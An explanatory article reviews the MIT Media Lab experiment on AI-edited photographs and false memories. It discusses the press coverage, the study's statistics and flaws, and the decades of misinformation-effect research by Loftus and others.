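# What the MIT Media Lab false-memory findings mean for AI photo editing, testimony and records

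## What was reported in October 2026, and how later information changes memory

In October 2026 the Washington Post drew wide public attention to a memory experiment from the MIT Media Lab. People in the experiment looked at ordinary photographs, and some of them then saw copies that the researchers had altered with AI. When asked about the originals, those people gave more wrong answers than people who had seen the originals twice, and they were more confident in their wrong answers. The experiment is part of about fifty years of psychological research on how information that reaches people after an event changes their memory of it. It matters outside psychology because people edit photographs on their phones, rely on them as a record of their lives, and sometimes offer them as evidence in court.

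### The coverage and the age of the experiment

The Post published its report, "Scientists are finding AI may make us remember things that never happened", on 15 October. Yildirim (2026) noted in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, that the newspaper had spoken to Pattie Maes, an MIT professor and one of the experiment's authors. According to Montoro (2026), in *Un experimento del MIT demuestra cómo la IA puede manipular lo que recordamos*, on the Argentine news site Infobae, the results had surprised Maes, and she told the Post that she considered all of this very dangerous. Going by Montoro's summary, the Post also covered research on how people remember political events, crimes and films, and on false details that come from conversations with AI as well as from images.

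Other outlets followed within days. Gizmodo, Infobae and the French site Clubic ran articles on 18 October, and the photography site PetaPixel and the hardware site HotHardware on 19 October. Readers could easily have taken the experiment for a new one. HotHardware's article, *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026), called it "a recent MIT study". A Chinese newsflash from DoNews, *研究证实AI篡改图像可植入虚假记忆* (2026), which carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, dated the experiment itself to October 2026.

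The findings were public at least two years before October 2026. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) posted *Synthetic Human Memories* in September 2024 as a preprint, a paper made public before formal publication. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) published the final version under the same title at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, held that year in Yokohama. MIT's library gives its date as 25 April 2025. The October 2026 coverage was a second or third round of press attention. The MIT Media Lab lists a New Scientist report from 26 September 2024 and a Bloomberg column from August 2025 among the earlier coverage. In the New Scientist report, which MIT News summarized, co-author Samantha Chan said the worst case was "when the user isn't aware of it".

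The dates matter because someone who came across the story in 2024, 2025 and 2026 could reasonably suppose that three teams had found the same thing, when all three stories are about one experiment with 200 participants. The experiment also used pictures altered with the AI tools of 2024. Those tools have changed a good deal since, so the size of the effect in the experiment doesn't measure how a current phone or editing program affects memory.

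Part of the confusion probably comes from newer work that reporters covered alongside the photo experiment. Loupia's Clubic article, *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* (2026), paired the altered photographs with a study in which people read a false AI summary of an accident video. That second study was recent. In late September, Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) covered work on misleading video summaries by researchers at Georgetown and the University of Washington.

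Some headlines also overstated the finding. Leong wrote of people who confidently remember events that never took place, and Loupia's headline referred to events that never existed, although the summary beneath it mentioned only invented details. The MIT experiment tested memory for details. One question asked whether participants remembered the bride smiling in the original picture, and a person who wrongly answers yes has still seen a real photograph of a bride. Yildirim cites a separate 2025 study in which deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) and AI-written texts left people with false memories of political scandals that never occurred. But a person who misremembers a facial expression would not necessarily accept a wholly invented event, and the photo experiment did not test whether they would.

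Yildirim and Loupia both extended the findings to the people who are supposed to check AI output for errors. They reasoned that if AI material can distort memory, it can also distort an expert's judgment. This may well be true, but the MIT participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no expertise in them and nothing to check, so the claim about expert supervisors needs other evidence.

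### The authors, and why Loftus is among them

Most of the October coverage named only Maes, one of the paper's five authors. The lead author, Pat Pataranutaporn, works at the Media Lab, as do Chan and Maes. Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok was at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce in Bangkok, and Elizabeth Loftus is a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine.

Loftus is the person most closely associated with the idea that later information can change a memory. In her August 2025 Bloomberg column, *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, Flam recounted how Loftus has spent fifty years showing how easily people come to remember things that never happened, particularly when police and prosecutors question witnesses. In one early experiment, Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates varied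 with the verb in the question, such as "smashed" or "contacted". In a later study, Loftus led a quarter of the participants to report a false memory of being lost in a shopping mall as children. In a more recent replication with more people, 35% did.

Loftus's presence on the paper helps explain the experiment's design, but it doesn't make the result any more certain, and a skeptic could add that she has a long-standing view to defend. Participants take something in, later receive a version with something wrong in it, and then answer questions about the original. Loftus used that sequence in the 1970s with slides and questions. The Media Lab team used it with photographs and AI edits, and in two companion studies with chatbots. In one, a chatbot asked misleading questions of people who had watched a video of a crime. In the other, a chatbot slipped false details into a conversation about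 an article.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe earlier work with altered pictures. Over three interviews, researchers showed adults a fake photograph from their own childhood and had them do guided imagery exercises, in which a person tries to picture the scene. Half of the participants developed a complete or partial false memory. A researcher had to make each picture by hand, win the participant's trust and conduct the interviews. The argument for studying AI is that anyone can now use software to edit a picture in seconds, without a psychologist present.

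This argument about scale is a good one. *AI-Edited Photos Can Lead People to Form False Memories* (gen-ai.news, 2026), a digest of the PetaPixel article, suggested a different argument, that AI edits stay in memory because they look much more realistic than older, cruder alterations. That is plausible, but no group in the MIT experiment saw edits made by hand, so the result cannot show that an AI edit distorts memory more than a skilled retoucher's work would.

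### Remembering as reconstruction

Loftus told Flam that people who hold the "tape recorder model" of memory fail to see that "memory is a constructive process". The brain puts a memory together from pieces it acquired at different times. If memory worked like a recording, it would be puzzling that later information can add to it, because a recording may fade or get lost but doesn't gain new scenes.

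A wedding guest notices some things, such as the rain and the length of the speeches, but never takes in others, such as whether the bride's father wore a tie. Within weeks, the guest has forgotten much of what they did notice. When somebody asks about the day five years later, the guest assembles an answer from what they still remember, a general idea of how weddings go, conversations with other guests, and the photographs that have been on the wall since. The guest usually experiences this as a single memory, unable to tell which parts came from the day and which came later. This is mostly harmless and often useful because the photographs and the other guests are usually right, but when they are wrong, the guest's memory can become wrong too.

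Post-event information is anything a person sees, hears or reads about an event after experiencing it, such as a friend's account, a newspaper story, the wording of a question or a photograph. It can be accurate or misleading. When misleading information makes people's memory less accurate, psychologists call the drop in accuracy the misinformation effect. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently, which the person believes is real. The term covers both an entire childhood episode that never occurred and a smile on a face that was not smiling, so headlines about invented episodes can come from experiments that tested only details like the smile.

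The last part of the definition, that the person believes the memory, separates a false memory from a lie or a guess. Pataranutaporn made the same point to Flam, saying that a forged web page can arouse suspicion but "people don't usually question their own memory".

### The stop sign and the yield sign

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) is the classic demonstration of the misinformation effect. Across five experiments and a pilot study, 1,242 people watched color slides of an accident in which a car hits a pedestrian. Some then received information that agreed with the slides, some received misleading information, and others received information unrelated to the detail being tested. Everyone then took a memory test.

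*Misinformation*, a chapter in an online textbook from the University of Prince Edward Island, describes how students saw a small red car and a stop sign. The experimenters then put the misleading information in an innocent-looking question, asking some of the students how fast the car had been traveling when it passed the yield sign. Anybody who tries to answer is thinking about speed and treats the wrong sign as a background detail.

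Loftus and colleagues tested memory with a yes-no test and a forced-choice test. In the yes-no test, participants looked at one item at a time and said whether they had seen it before. In the forced-choice test, they saw two versions, such as one with a stop sign and one with a yield sign, and had to pick the one from the original series. Misled participants were less accurate on both tests.

People often forget road signs, with or without a misleading question, so a single wrong answer doesn't show that misinformation caused the error. Only a difference between people who received the misleading detail and people who did not can show that the detail had an effect. The MIT experiment needs the same comparison, because even participants who saw the unaltered photographs twice got some answers wrong.

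FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025, and records it as successful. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than the others.

Many people who accept a yield sign in place of a stop sign they saw minutes earlier do so partly because they never notice the conflict. People are more likely to take on a false detail when they don't immediately spot that it disagrees with what they remember, and they have little to compare it with if they barely registered the original. Someone who does notice may still accept the false detail, thinking "I could have sworn it was a stop sign" but deciding that the questioner must know better.

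Another part is source confusion, which means remembering a detail but attributing it to the wrong source. BBC Science Focus' *AI has probably already faked one of your memories* illustrates the problem with two clips of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, one real and one made with AI. A viewer may remember both clips well and still be unable to tell which event really happened. In the 1978 experiment, the participant came across the yield sign in a question but remembered it as part of the slides.

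Edited photographs are well suited to producing this kind of mistake. Participants read the question about the yield sign but saw the accident in pictures, so they had at least some chance of keeping the two apart. An edited photograph and its original are both pictures and are almost identical, so someone who has seen both and remembers a smile has to work out which one it came from. People also tend to check doubtful memories against photographs, which doesn't help if the photograph has been edited.

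### Four questions that the coverage ran together

Pataranutaporn and colleagues open their paper with an example in which someone takes a photograph and an automatic filter removes the bystanders without keeping the original. The scene later becomes relevant to a criminal case. The photographer looks at the edited picture, comes to remember the scene that way, and gives false testimony. The experiment did not test this sequence of events, and each step needs its own evidence.

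Memory experiments can test whether an edited image changes what a person remembers. This is the only one of the four questions that the MIT team tested directly. The answer may depend on how well the person knew the scene, how much time has passed, and whether they made the edit themselves.

A family album or a phone's photo library can be wrong even if everyone who was there remembers the day correctly. The photographer may know that an uncle was standing on the left before the software removed him. Grandchildren who were not there have no memory of the day for the picture to distort, but they will have only the picture to go by.

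A witness's testimony depends on memory, but also on how the police ask questions, how sure the witness feels, and whether the witness is willing to answer "I don't know". A person who has seen an altered image may still describe the event accurately. Another person may have a false memory that nobody ever asks about.

Judges and juries seldom have only one person's recollection to rely on. If an honest witness remembers a street without bystanders, but the untouched original still on the phone shows three, the court can use the original to correct the witness's account. If the filter kept no original, an accurate witness may have to contradict the edited photograph, and the court has to decide which to believe.

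## What the MIT experiment did and found

Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 people living in the United States to test whether an edited image changes what a person remembers. They recruited equal numbers of women and men through CloudResearch, a company that finds participants for online studies. Participants were 20 to 73 years old, with an average age of 38. The researchers preregistered the experiment by filing their plan in advance, but the registration was still private when the preprint came out, so its first readers could not compare the analysis with the plan.

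The detailed statistics come from that 2024 preprint. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the same main figures in the abstract of the 2025 CHI version. Each of the four groups had 50 people, and the group with the strongest effect had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group and 1.19 times the confidence in them.

### The wedding photograph, step by step

The team picked 24 copyright-free photographs, including politicians shaking hands, views from a trip, a portrait of a NASA astronaut and a wedding. The participants presumably didn't know the couple, so they would have remembered the wedding only from what they saw on screen.

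The participants did not know a memory test was coming. The researchers told them they would see some images, then "filtered" versions of them, and would give feedback on the filter. The consent form had warned that the study might involve deception. Someone who expects questions about a bride's face will look at it more carefully than someone who thinks the study is about filters, and most people who scroll past a photograph don't expect questions about it.

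Participants had two minutes to view the first set, or about five seconds per photograph. They could swipe forward and back, much as on Instagram, so some may have spent much longer than others looking at the bride. They could not return to the set after finishing it.

Everyone then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Memory researchers use filler tasks like this to stop participants from going over what they have just seen. The game also separated the two sets of pictures, but for much less time than the months or years that usually pass before people look through wedding photographs again.

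The researchers randomly assigned people to the four groups, and each group saw a different second set. The control group saw the same wedding photograph again. Another group saw a copy in which the researchers had changed the bride's expression with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. The other two groups watched five-second clips that the researchers had made from photographs with Dream Machine, Luma's video generator. One group saw a clip of the original wedding photograph, and the other saw a clip of the edited one.

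The team let Dream Machine choose the movement for most pictures and wrote instructions only for a few that gave the software trouble. Even a clip of an unaltered photograph contained invented movement, because a still picture doesn't record how a bride's face moved over the next five seconds.

All four groups saw a label describing the second set of pictures as enhanced, including the control group, whose pictures had not been changed. Comparing the groups therefore cannot show how much the label helped.

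Finally, participants answered 24 questions, one about each original photograph. For the wedding, they saw the picture with the key detail masked and read, "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure. They then rated their confidence from 1 ("extremely lacking confidence") to 7 ("extremely confident").

Suppose that the bride had a neutral expression in the original and a smile in the edited copy. If a participant agreed that she was smiling in the original, the researchers recorded a false memory, although it is open to dispute whether every wrong answer is one. "Disagree" was the correct answer, and the researchers counted "unsure" separately. If the edit had removed a smile instead, "agree" would have been correct. The researchers balanced questions about added details against questions about removed ones, so a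 participant who tended to agree would have been right about some photographs and wrong about others.

### Twelve altered photographs and twelve for comparison

Only 12 of the 24 photographs had an altered version. Besides the change of expression, the researchers changed a runner's ethnicity, the gender of someone in a group and the time of day in one picture, and replaced the background of another. They removed military uniforms and the melting ice in a landscape, and added a military vehicle and a stop sign. Loftus had also used a stop sign in her slides in the 1970s.

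The researchers left the other 12 photographs unedited for every group and used them to check that the groups were alike. On these photographs, the groups showed no significant differences in wrong answers, correct answers, unsure answers or confidence. If the people who saw edited photographs had worse memories or had paid less attention, they should have done worse on these as well.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that the groups were identical, and the team does not give the number of errors on these 12 pictures. But the researchers also assigned people at random, which is itself a good reason to expect similar groups. The check also suggests that the edits affected memory of particular pictures and not memory in general, because people who saw 12 altered photographs mixed in with 12 unaltered ones did not become noticeably less accurate about the unaltered ones.

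### How many more errors people made

The main results cover only the 12 photographs that had an altered version. In the table, the share of unsure answers is 100% minus the shares of wrong and correct answers.

| What the group saw the second time | Wrong answers | Wrong answers out of 12 | Correct answers | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photos (control) | 18.9% | 2.27 | 66.2% | 15.0% |
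| Videos of unedited photos | 23.7% | 2.84 | 58.2% | 18.2% |
| Edited photos | 31.4% | 3.77 | 53.9% | 14.7% |
| Videos of edited photos | 38.7% | 4.64 | 43.8% | 17.5% |

People in the control group saw the same photographs twice within a few minutes and still got more than two questions in 12 wrong, presumably because they had forgotten a detail, never noticed it, misread the question or guessed. As with the road signs in the 1978 experiment, only the errors above that level can be attributed to the altered pictures.

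The figure of 2.05 times, which the MIT Media Lab rounds to 2 in its summary, is 38.7% divided by 18.9%. In absolute terms, people who saw videos of edited photos made about 2.4 more errors in 12 questions than the control group, and people who saw edited photos as stills made 1.5 more. Both comparisons are correct, but "twice as many false memories" can easily be misread as twice as many people having them. The researchers counted answers, not people. Even in the group with the most errors, the average participant gave more correct answers (5.26) than wrong ones (4.64).

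An average shift of 2.4 errors is large compared with the ordinary differences between people, since individual scores within a group varied by around two. In standard deviations, the usual measure of that variation, the gap is about 1.2 for videos of edited photos and 0.8 for edited stills. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 a large effect.

Seeing conflicting versions of an image, such as a neutral bride and then a smiling one, did not make people much more likely to say they were unsure. The share of unsure answers stayed between about 15% and 18% in all four groups, with no significant difference between them. Most of the additional wrong answers replaced correct ones.

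The team tested edited and unedited pictures both as stills and as clips, so the effect of editing can be separated from that of animation. Averaged over stills and clips, editing added about 1.65 errors in 12. Averaged over edited and unedited pictures, animation added about 0.7. Editing thus seems to have mattered more than twice as much as animation, although the experiment's highest figure, the 2.05 times in the paper's abstract, comes from combining the two.

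### Which differences were statistically significant

By convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The researchers first tested whether the four groups differed at all, then compared them in pairs. For wrong answers, the overall difference was very clear, but the results for the pairs were more mixed. Chance alone would produce an overall difference that large less than once in a million times.

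The table shows where Pataranutaporn and colleagues report a significant difference between two groups. The researchers built the combined score in the last column from accuracy and confidence.

| Groups compared | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and edited photos | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control and videos of edited photos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
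| Control and videos of unedited photos | No | No | No | No |
| Edited photos and videos of edited photos | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Videos of unedited photos and videos of edited photos | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Videos of unedited photos and edited photos | No | No | No | No |

The most secure finding is that people who saw edited photos, as stills or as videos, made more errors than people who saw the originals twice. This finding is also the most relevant to photo editing, and it doesn't depend on video.

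Turning the edited photos into videos probably did some additional harm to memory, but the evidence that it increased the number of false memories is weaker than the preprint suggests. The researchers write that animation further increased that number, and people who saw the videos did make more errors than people who saw the edited stills, 4.64 compared with 3.77. However, the researchers report that this difference was not significant. They do report significant differences in correct answers, confidence and the combined score.

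Participants who watched videos of unedited photos made 25% more errors than the control group, according to the preprint. That is a difference of about half an error in 12 questions. With some 50 people in each group, it could easily be due to chance, though it could also be real. The team analyzed the four groups separately. Pooling them to compare all the stills with all the clips, with about 100 people on each side, would have given the team a better chance of detecting a modest effect of animation.

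For the combined score, the researchers gave each correct answer a value of 1, each wrong answer −1 and each unsure answer 0, multiplied that value by the participant's confidence rating, and added up the results. A participant who wrongly remembered the bride smiling and rated their confidence at 6 lost six points. A participant who was right about all 12 photographs and extremely confident every time would have scored 84.

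The average was 32.1 for the control group, 24.8 for the group with videos of unedited photos, 15.8 for edited photos and 3.0 for videos of edited photos. In the last group, confident errors almost canceled out confident correct answers, so a listener who weighted each answer by how confident the speaker seemed would have learned very little from the group's answers.

The preprint contains a few statistical errors. In one place it gives a probability of 8.246, which is impossible and probably a misprint for 0.8246. The researchers also treat a test result below 0.05 as a sign that the combined scores follow a normal distribution, when it indicates the opposite. In the methods section, they say they will use the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, but in the results section they use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These errors don't undermine the main finding about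 wrong answers, because the probabilities there are so small that any reasonable method would lead to the same conclusion.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

The evidence on confidence is much weaker, and this is the result the press most often exaggerated. Average confidence in wrong answers was 4.54 in the control group, 4.38 for videos of unedited photos, 5.03 for edited photos and 5.41 for videos of edited photos. Only the 5.41 was significantly higher than the control group's average.

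So the experiment supports the claim that people who saw AI-generated videos of edited photos were more confident in their errors, but not the same claim about people who saw edited photographs, which phone users mostly make and look at. Leong's headline attributed overconfidence to AI in general. According to InternetUA's *ШІ здатний змінювати спогади людей* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on the Post's report, people who viewed altered images expressed absolute confidence in their false memories. On the researchers' scale, 5 means "somewhat confident" and 6 means "very confident", so no group's average came near absolute confidence.

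The journalists had some excuse, because the researchers tie the higher confidence to videos of edited photos in their abstract but write more broadly in their discussion that edited images gave people a misplaced sense of certainty. The discussion also has the heading "AI-Edited Content Boosts False Memories with Alarming Confidence". The MIT Media Lab's summary also mentions increased confidence without limiting it to one group.

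Even for videos of edited photos, the confidence result calls for caution. The figure of 1.19 times comes from dividing 5.41 by 4.54, but ratios mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The increase was 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. The overall test for a difference in confidence gave a p-value of 0.035, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Elsewhere in the same analysis, however, the researchers use a threshold of about 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by seven, and their main analysis contains seven tests. The confidence result would fail that stricter threshold, though the result for wrong answers would pass it easily.

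The team's method of calculating the averages may also be flawed. Confidence ratings for wrong answers varied almost twice as much in the control group as in the group that saw edited photos. One possible explanation is that people in the control group made fewer errors, so each person's average rests on fewer ratings and is less stable. Another is that some people made no errors on the 12 photographs, so they had no ratings to average, and the analysis may have counted them as zeros. That would have lowered the average most in the groups with the fewest errors.

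A few of them would be enough to matter. If the team had counted six error-free control participants as zeros in the average, the rest of the group would have averaged about 5.2, close to the 5.4 for videos of edited photos. The preprint doesn't explain how the team handled such participants, and the team may well have excluded them. Until somebody checks the data, the increase in confidence is best treated as tentative.

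### Which edits had the most effect

The researchers also sorted the edits into changes to people, to objects and to the environment. They present this part as exploratory and give averages without testing whether the differences between types are significant.

| Type of edit | Control | Videos of unedited photos | Edited photos | Videos of edited photos | Last group divided by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
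| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 2.4 |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% | 2.3 |
| Environment | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% | 3.5 |

In the text of the preprint, the researchers put the rate for environment edits at 2.2 times the control group's. Their own averages, 33.3% for environment edits and 9.5% for the control group, make it 3.5 times. The 2.2 figure matches the table's averages for edits to people in still photographs, 41.8% and 19.0%, so the team may have copied the ratio from the wrong place. The correct ratio strengthens their point about the environment because it is clearly the largest of the three.

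The ratio for environment edits may not be the most important number, because it is high largely as a result of the control group making so few errors on those pictures. In percentage points, edits to people had the biggest effect. Errors rose by 26 points between the control group and videos of edited photos, compared with 24 for the environment and 21 for objects. The gap was wider for edited stills, with increases of 23 points for people and 15 for the environment. The researchers suggest that details about people are "less susceptible to additional distortion" from AI, which is hard to reconcile with their averages.

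Changes to people matter a lot for ordinary photo editing, where a smile is among the first things someone might want to fix. The wedding photograph is in this category, but the team doesn't report results for single photographs. The 41.8% is an average over the bride and other pictures, so the bride's smile could have misled far more or far fewer people.

The results were different for objects. Adding or removing an object in a still photograph raised the error rate by only about five points, but in the videos the rate was 21 points higher than in the control group. A moving military vehicle may be harder to overlook than a parked one, but this is a guess based on very few pictures.

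The averages imply that each category contained three photographs, which fits the nine edits that the researchers describe. This part of the analysis therefore leaves out three of the 12 altered photographs, but their error rates can be worked out by subtraction. The control group got about 31% of the questions on those three wrong, and people who saw videos of the edited versions got about 39% wrong. These three were hard for everyone, and altering them made little difference. Roughly nine-tenths of the additional errors in the most affected group came from the other nine photographs.

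The doubling is an average over 12 particular edits, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for edits in general. A different set could easily have produced a larger or smaller overall effect, because some changes are more noticeable or more believable than others, and some replace details that people had hardly taken in.

The result was more consistent across subject matter. The researchers divided the same 12 photographs into daily life, news, and documentary or archive pictures, four of each. Errors differed significantly between the participant groups in all three categories. The evidence was strongest for news pictures and weakest for daily life, the category closest to a personal photo library, but even the daily life result passed the stricter threshold the team used for this analysis.

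### Age, skepticism and experience with filters

The researchers also looked for personal characteristics associated with the number of false memories. They asked about age, gender, education, memory, familiarity with image filters and trust in official information. Only age was significantly related to the number of errors, and younger people made more of them.

The effect was small. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false memories, so a 60-year-old would have had about one fewer than a 30-year-old with otherwise similar answers. The researchers warn against overinterpreting this. They suggest that younger people may be less suspicious of filtered pictures because they are more used to them, or may pay attention to pictures differently, but they tested neither explanation.

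The researchers also describe younger people as more susceptible to AI-induced false memories, which goes a little further than their analysis. To show that, they would need to find that edited pictures raised the error rate more among younger participants than among older ones. The reported results show only that younger participants made more errors. Some may have hurried through the pictures, which would produce errors in the control group too.

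Skepticism made no significant difference, and the researchers conclude that even people with a critical view of the media may be vulnerable. But the questions measured distrust of institutions, asking participants how far they agreed, for example, that the official media provides false information or that the World Health Organization hides its true interests. A person can believe both of these things and never wonder whether a wedding photograph is genuine. The experiment did not measure skepticism about images, which seems more likely to help.

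Familiarity with filters had no significant effect either. The team measured it with a single question that asked participants to rate their own familiarity from 1 to 7. Somebody who uses beauty filters every day and somebody who knows how to detect an edit could both have chosen 7.

The memory questions were not very demanding. In one, participants judged whether they could look once at pictures of 16 common objects and remember the names of two. Nearly everyone can do that, so the answers probably did little to distinguish good memories from poor ones. With 200 participants and measures this rough, the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect from a good memory, experience with filters or a skeptical attitude.

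## When a wrong answer counts as a false memory

Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted every incorrect answer as a false memory. But people can get a question wrong without believing they remember anything. Psychologists, with Loftus on one side, have argued since the 1980s about why people make such errors, and so about whether they could still recover the right answer. Neither side would doubt that the people who saw edited photographs made more errors.

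### Several ways to misremember a smile

Suppose again that the bride had a neutral expression in the original photograph and a smile in the edited copy, and that a participant agrees she was smiling in the original.

The edit may have damaged the participant's memory of the neutral face. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, call this memory impairment and allow that later information may either change the stored memory or leave it intact but harder to retrieve. Either way, the participant once knew the right answer and lost it because of the edit.

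Alternatively, the participant may remember both faces but not know which picture each one came from. In this case, called source confusion, the memory of the neutral face is unchanged, but the participant attributes it to the wrong picture.

Another possibility is that the participant never noticed the bride's expression. They had about five seconds per photograph and may have spent them looking at the dress. When the smiling copy came up, they noticed the smile, remembered nothing that contradicted it, and assumed she had been smiling in the original too. They may sincerely believe they remember a smiling bride in the original, so "false memory" is a fair description, but the edit filled a gap rather than taking away a true memory.

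The participant may also have guessed, or may have misread the question and described the second picture. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) suggest that someone may remember both versions and trust the later one more. That seems less likely in the MIT experiment than in the older ones, because the researchers had told participants that the second set was "filtered", which gave them a reason to trust the first.

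### The hammer and the screwdriver

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the classic experiments had not shown damage to memory. In their own experiment, people watched slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair in an office. Some saw him with a hammer and then read an account that called it a screwdriver. Others read an account that called it only a tool. In the standard test, which Loftus had used, participants then choose between the hammer and the screwdriver.

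To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose each group has 100 people, and 40 in each remember the hammer. In the control group, the other 60 guess and 30 of them are right, for a total of 70 correct answers. In the misled group, 30 of the other 60 remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 are right. The misled group gets 55 correct answers, 15 fewer than the control group, even though the false account made no one forget the hammer.

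McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore devised a modified test, in which people choose between the hammer and a tool that nobody has mentioned, such as a wrench. The 30 people who remember the screwdriver can no longer pick it, so they have to guess, and both groups should get 70 right. If the misled group does worse, the false account must have harmed their memory of the hammer. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the groups and concluded that misleading information does not impair memory of the original event.

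Despite their objection, the practical danger remains largely the same. A witness who never noticed whether a man was holding anything and later picked up the detail from an altered picture will give the same wrong evidence as a witness whose memory the picture damaged. But the two cases call for different remedies, because careful questioning might bring back a memory that is only hard to reach but can't bring back one that never formed.

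### What later researchers found

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the "no impairment" view was plausible but that the modified test might not be sensitive enough to detect a small effect. With the invented numbers, if the false account made ten of the 40 people forget the hammer, five of those ten would still guess correctly. The misled group would then score 65 instead of 70, a gap that an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss.

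Others thought the modified test missed some kinds of impairment. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the choice between two items with a yes-no question. Belli and colleagues explain one way the type of test could matter. Someone who sees the screwdriver among the options may stop searching their memory before they recall the hammer. If the screwdriver isn't an option, they search longer and may recall the hammer. In line with this, Loftus and other researchers had found in 1989 that misled people took longer to pick the right item on the modified test.

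By 1994, several teams had found impairment on the modified test when the original detail was conspicuous and people waited three to seven days before answering, though other experiments had found none. Experiments with details at the edge of the picture and delays of under half an hour had mostly found no impairment.

Belli and colleagues then looked for impairment at short delays with a different test. They warned people that the written account contained errors and asked them to report everything they remembered from both the slides and the account. People who remembered both the hammer and the screwdriver could therefore report both.

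In the first of their four experiments, 72 students recalled 36.8% of the details that the account had contradicted and 47.2% of the details it had described neutrally. Part of this gap came from guessing. When the researchers ran the same procedure with 36 people who had never seen the critical details, they guessed right 7.8% of the time for neutral details and 2.8% for contradicted ones. This 5-point gap is about half of the original difference. A third experiment, with 288 students, controlled for guessing more thoroughly, and people still recalled fewer of the contradicted details.

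The second experiment gave the clearest evidence of source confusion. The researchers asked 77 high school students to report separately what they had seen in the slides and what they had read in the account. The students reported false details from the account 103 times, and in 33 of those cases they said they had also seen the detail in the slides, despite the warning.

More recent work tends to support the view that the original memory often survives. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* describes a study by Shao and colleagues in which the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, kept distinct traces of the original scene and the misleading information. On this account, people make errors when they retrieve the wrong trace. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* cites many experiments in which a warning reduced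 the misinformation effect, and some warnings work even when people hear them only after the misinformation. This also suggests that the original memory survives, because a warning could hardly help someone remember a detail that later information had erased.

The evidence supports different explanations for different errors. Some memory impairment is real, source confusion is common, and guessing can account for much of a result if researchers don't control for it.

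### Why the MIT answers fit all of these explanations

The table shows how people would do on two tests that could tell the explanations apart, compared with people who saw the original once and never saw an edit.

| Explanation for the error | A test that leaves out the edited detail | A test that asks for both versions and their sources |
|---|---|---|
| The edit damaged the original memory | More errors | People recall the original detail less often |
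| People confuse the two pictures | No difference | People recall both details but assign some to the wrong picture |
| People never stored the original detail | No difference | People recall the edited detail, and the original as often as others do |
| People guessed or described the second picture | No difference | People leave blanks, or give both details correctly |

The MIT team used neither test. One of the available answers always matched the edited picture, as the screwdriver did in the standard test. A modified test would be easy to design for the bride, since the researchers could ask people to choose between a neutral face and a frown. It would be harder for an added stop sign, because the original had no sign.

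The "unsure" option probably removed some guesses, but people differ in how willing they are to admit that they don't know. The confidence ratings also don't show whether a wrong answer is a false memory. A person who never noticed the bride's expression in the first picture, but clearly remembers her smile in the second, could be very confident. So could a person who thought the question was about the second picture and remembered that picture accurately.

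The wording may have encouraged this last mistake. The wedding question refers to "the original picture", but another example in the preprint, "Did you remember seeing military presence in the picture?", doesn't specify which picture. If participants saw the question in that form, someone who had just looked at an added military vehicle could reasonably have said yes. The researchers had also told participants to expect questions about the filter, and the preprint doesn't report any instruction that every question was about the originals. It is unknown how many errors came from this mistake.

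The choice of control group is a larger problem. People in the control group saw the bride's neutral face twice, while people who saw the edited photograph saw her neutral face once. A second look at the right answer should have helped the control group do better even if the edit had not affected anyone's memory. In the second experiment by Belli and colleagues, students correctly answered 65% of questions about details that appeared in both the slides and the account, and 32% of those about details that appeared only in the slides. The comparison is rough because the details were different, but repetition clearly can make a large difference.

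Loftus's 1978 study included people who received information unrelated to the tested detail, but the MIT experiment had no such group. That group could have seen each original once, followed by unrelated pictures or a copy with the tested detail, such as the bride's face, covered. Its error count would have measured how often people answer wrongly without a reminder or a false detail, and would probably have been higher than the control group's 2.27 out of 12. The 12 unedited photographs can't provide this baseline, because every group saw them twice.

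Part of the reported doubling therefore reflects the benefit of seeing the original again, and the published figures don't show how large that part is. The comparison is still the right one for someone deciding whether to keep the original or the edited copy in an album, since they will be looking at one or the other for years. But it probably overstates the effect as evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that AI images can "implant" false memories.

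### Doctored pictures before generative AI

None of these explanations depends on AI. Loftus, Dario Sacchi and Franca Agnoli, the latter two of the University of Padua, had already tested pictures that people altered with ordinary software. According to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), 299 participants looked at original or doctored photographs of two protests, one in Beijing's Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the other against war, in Rome in 2003.

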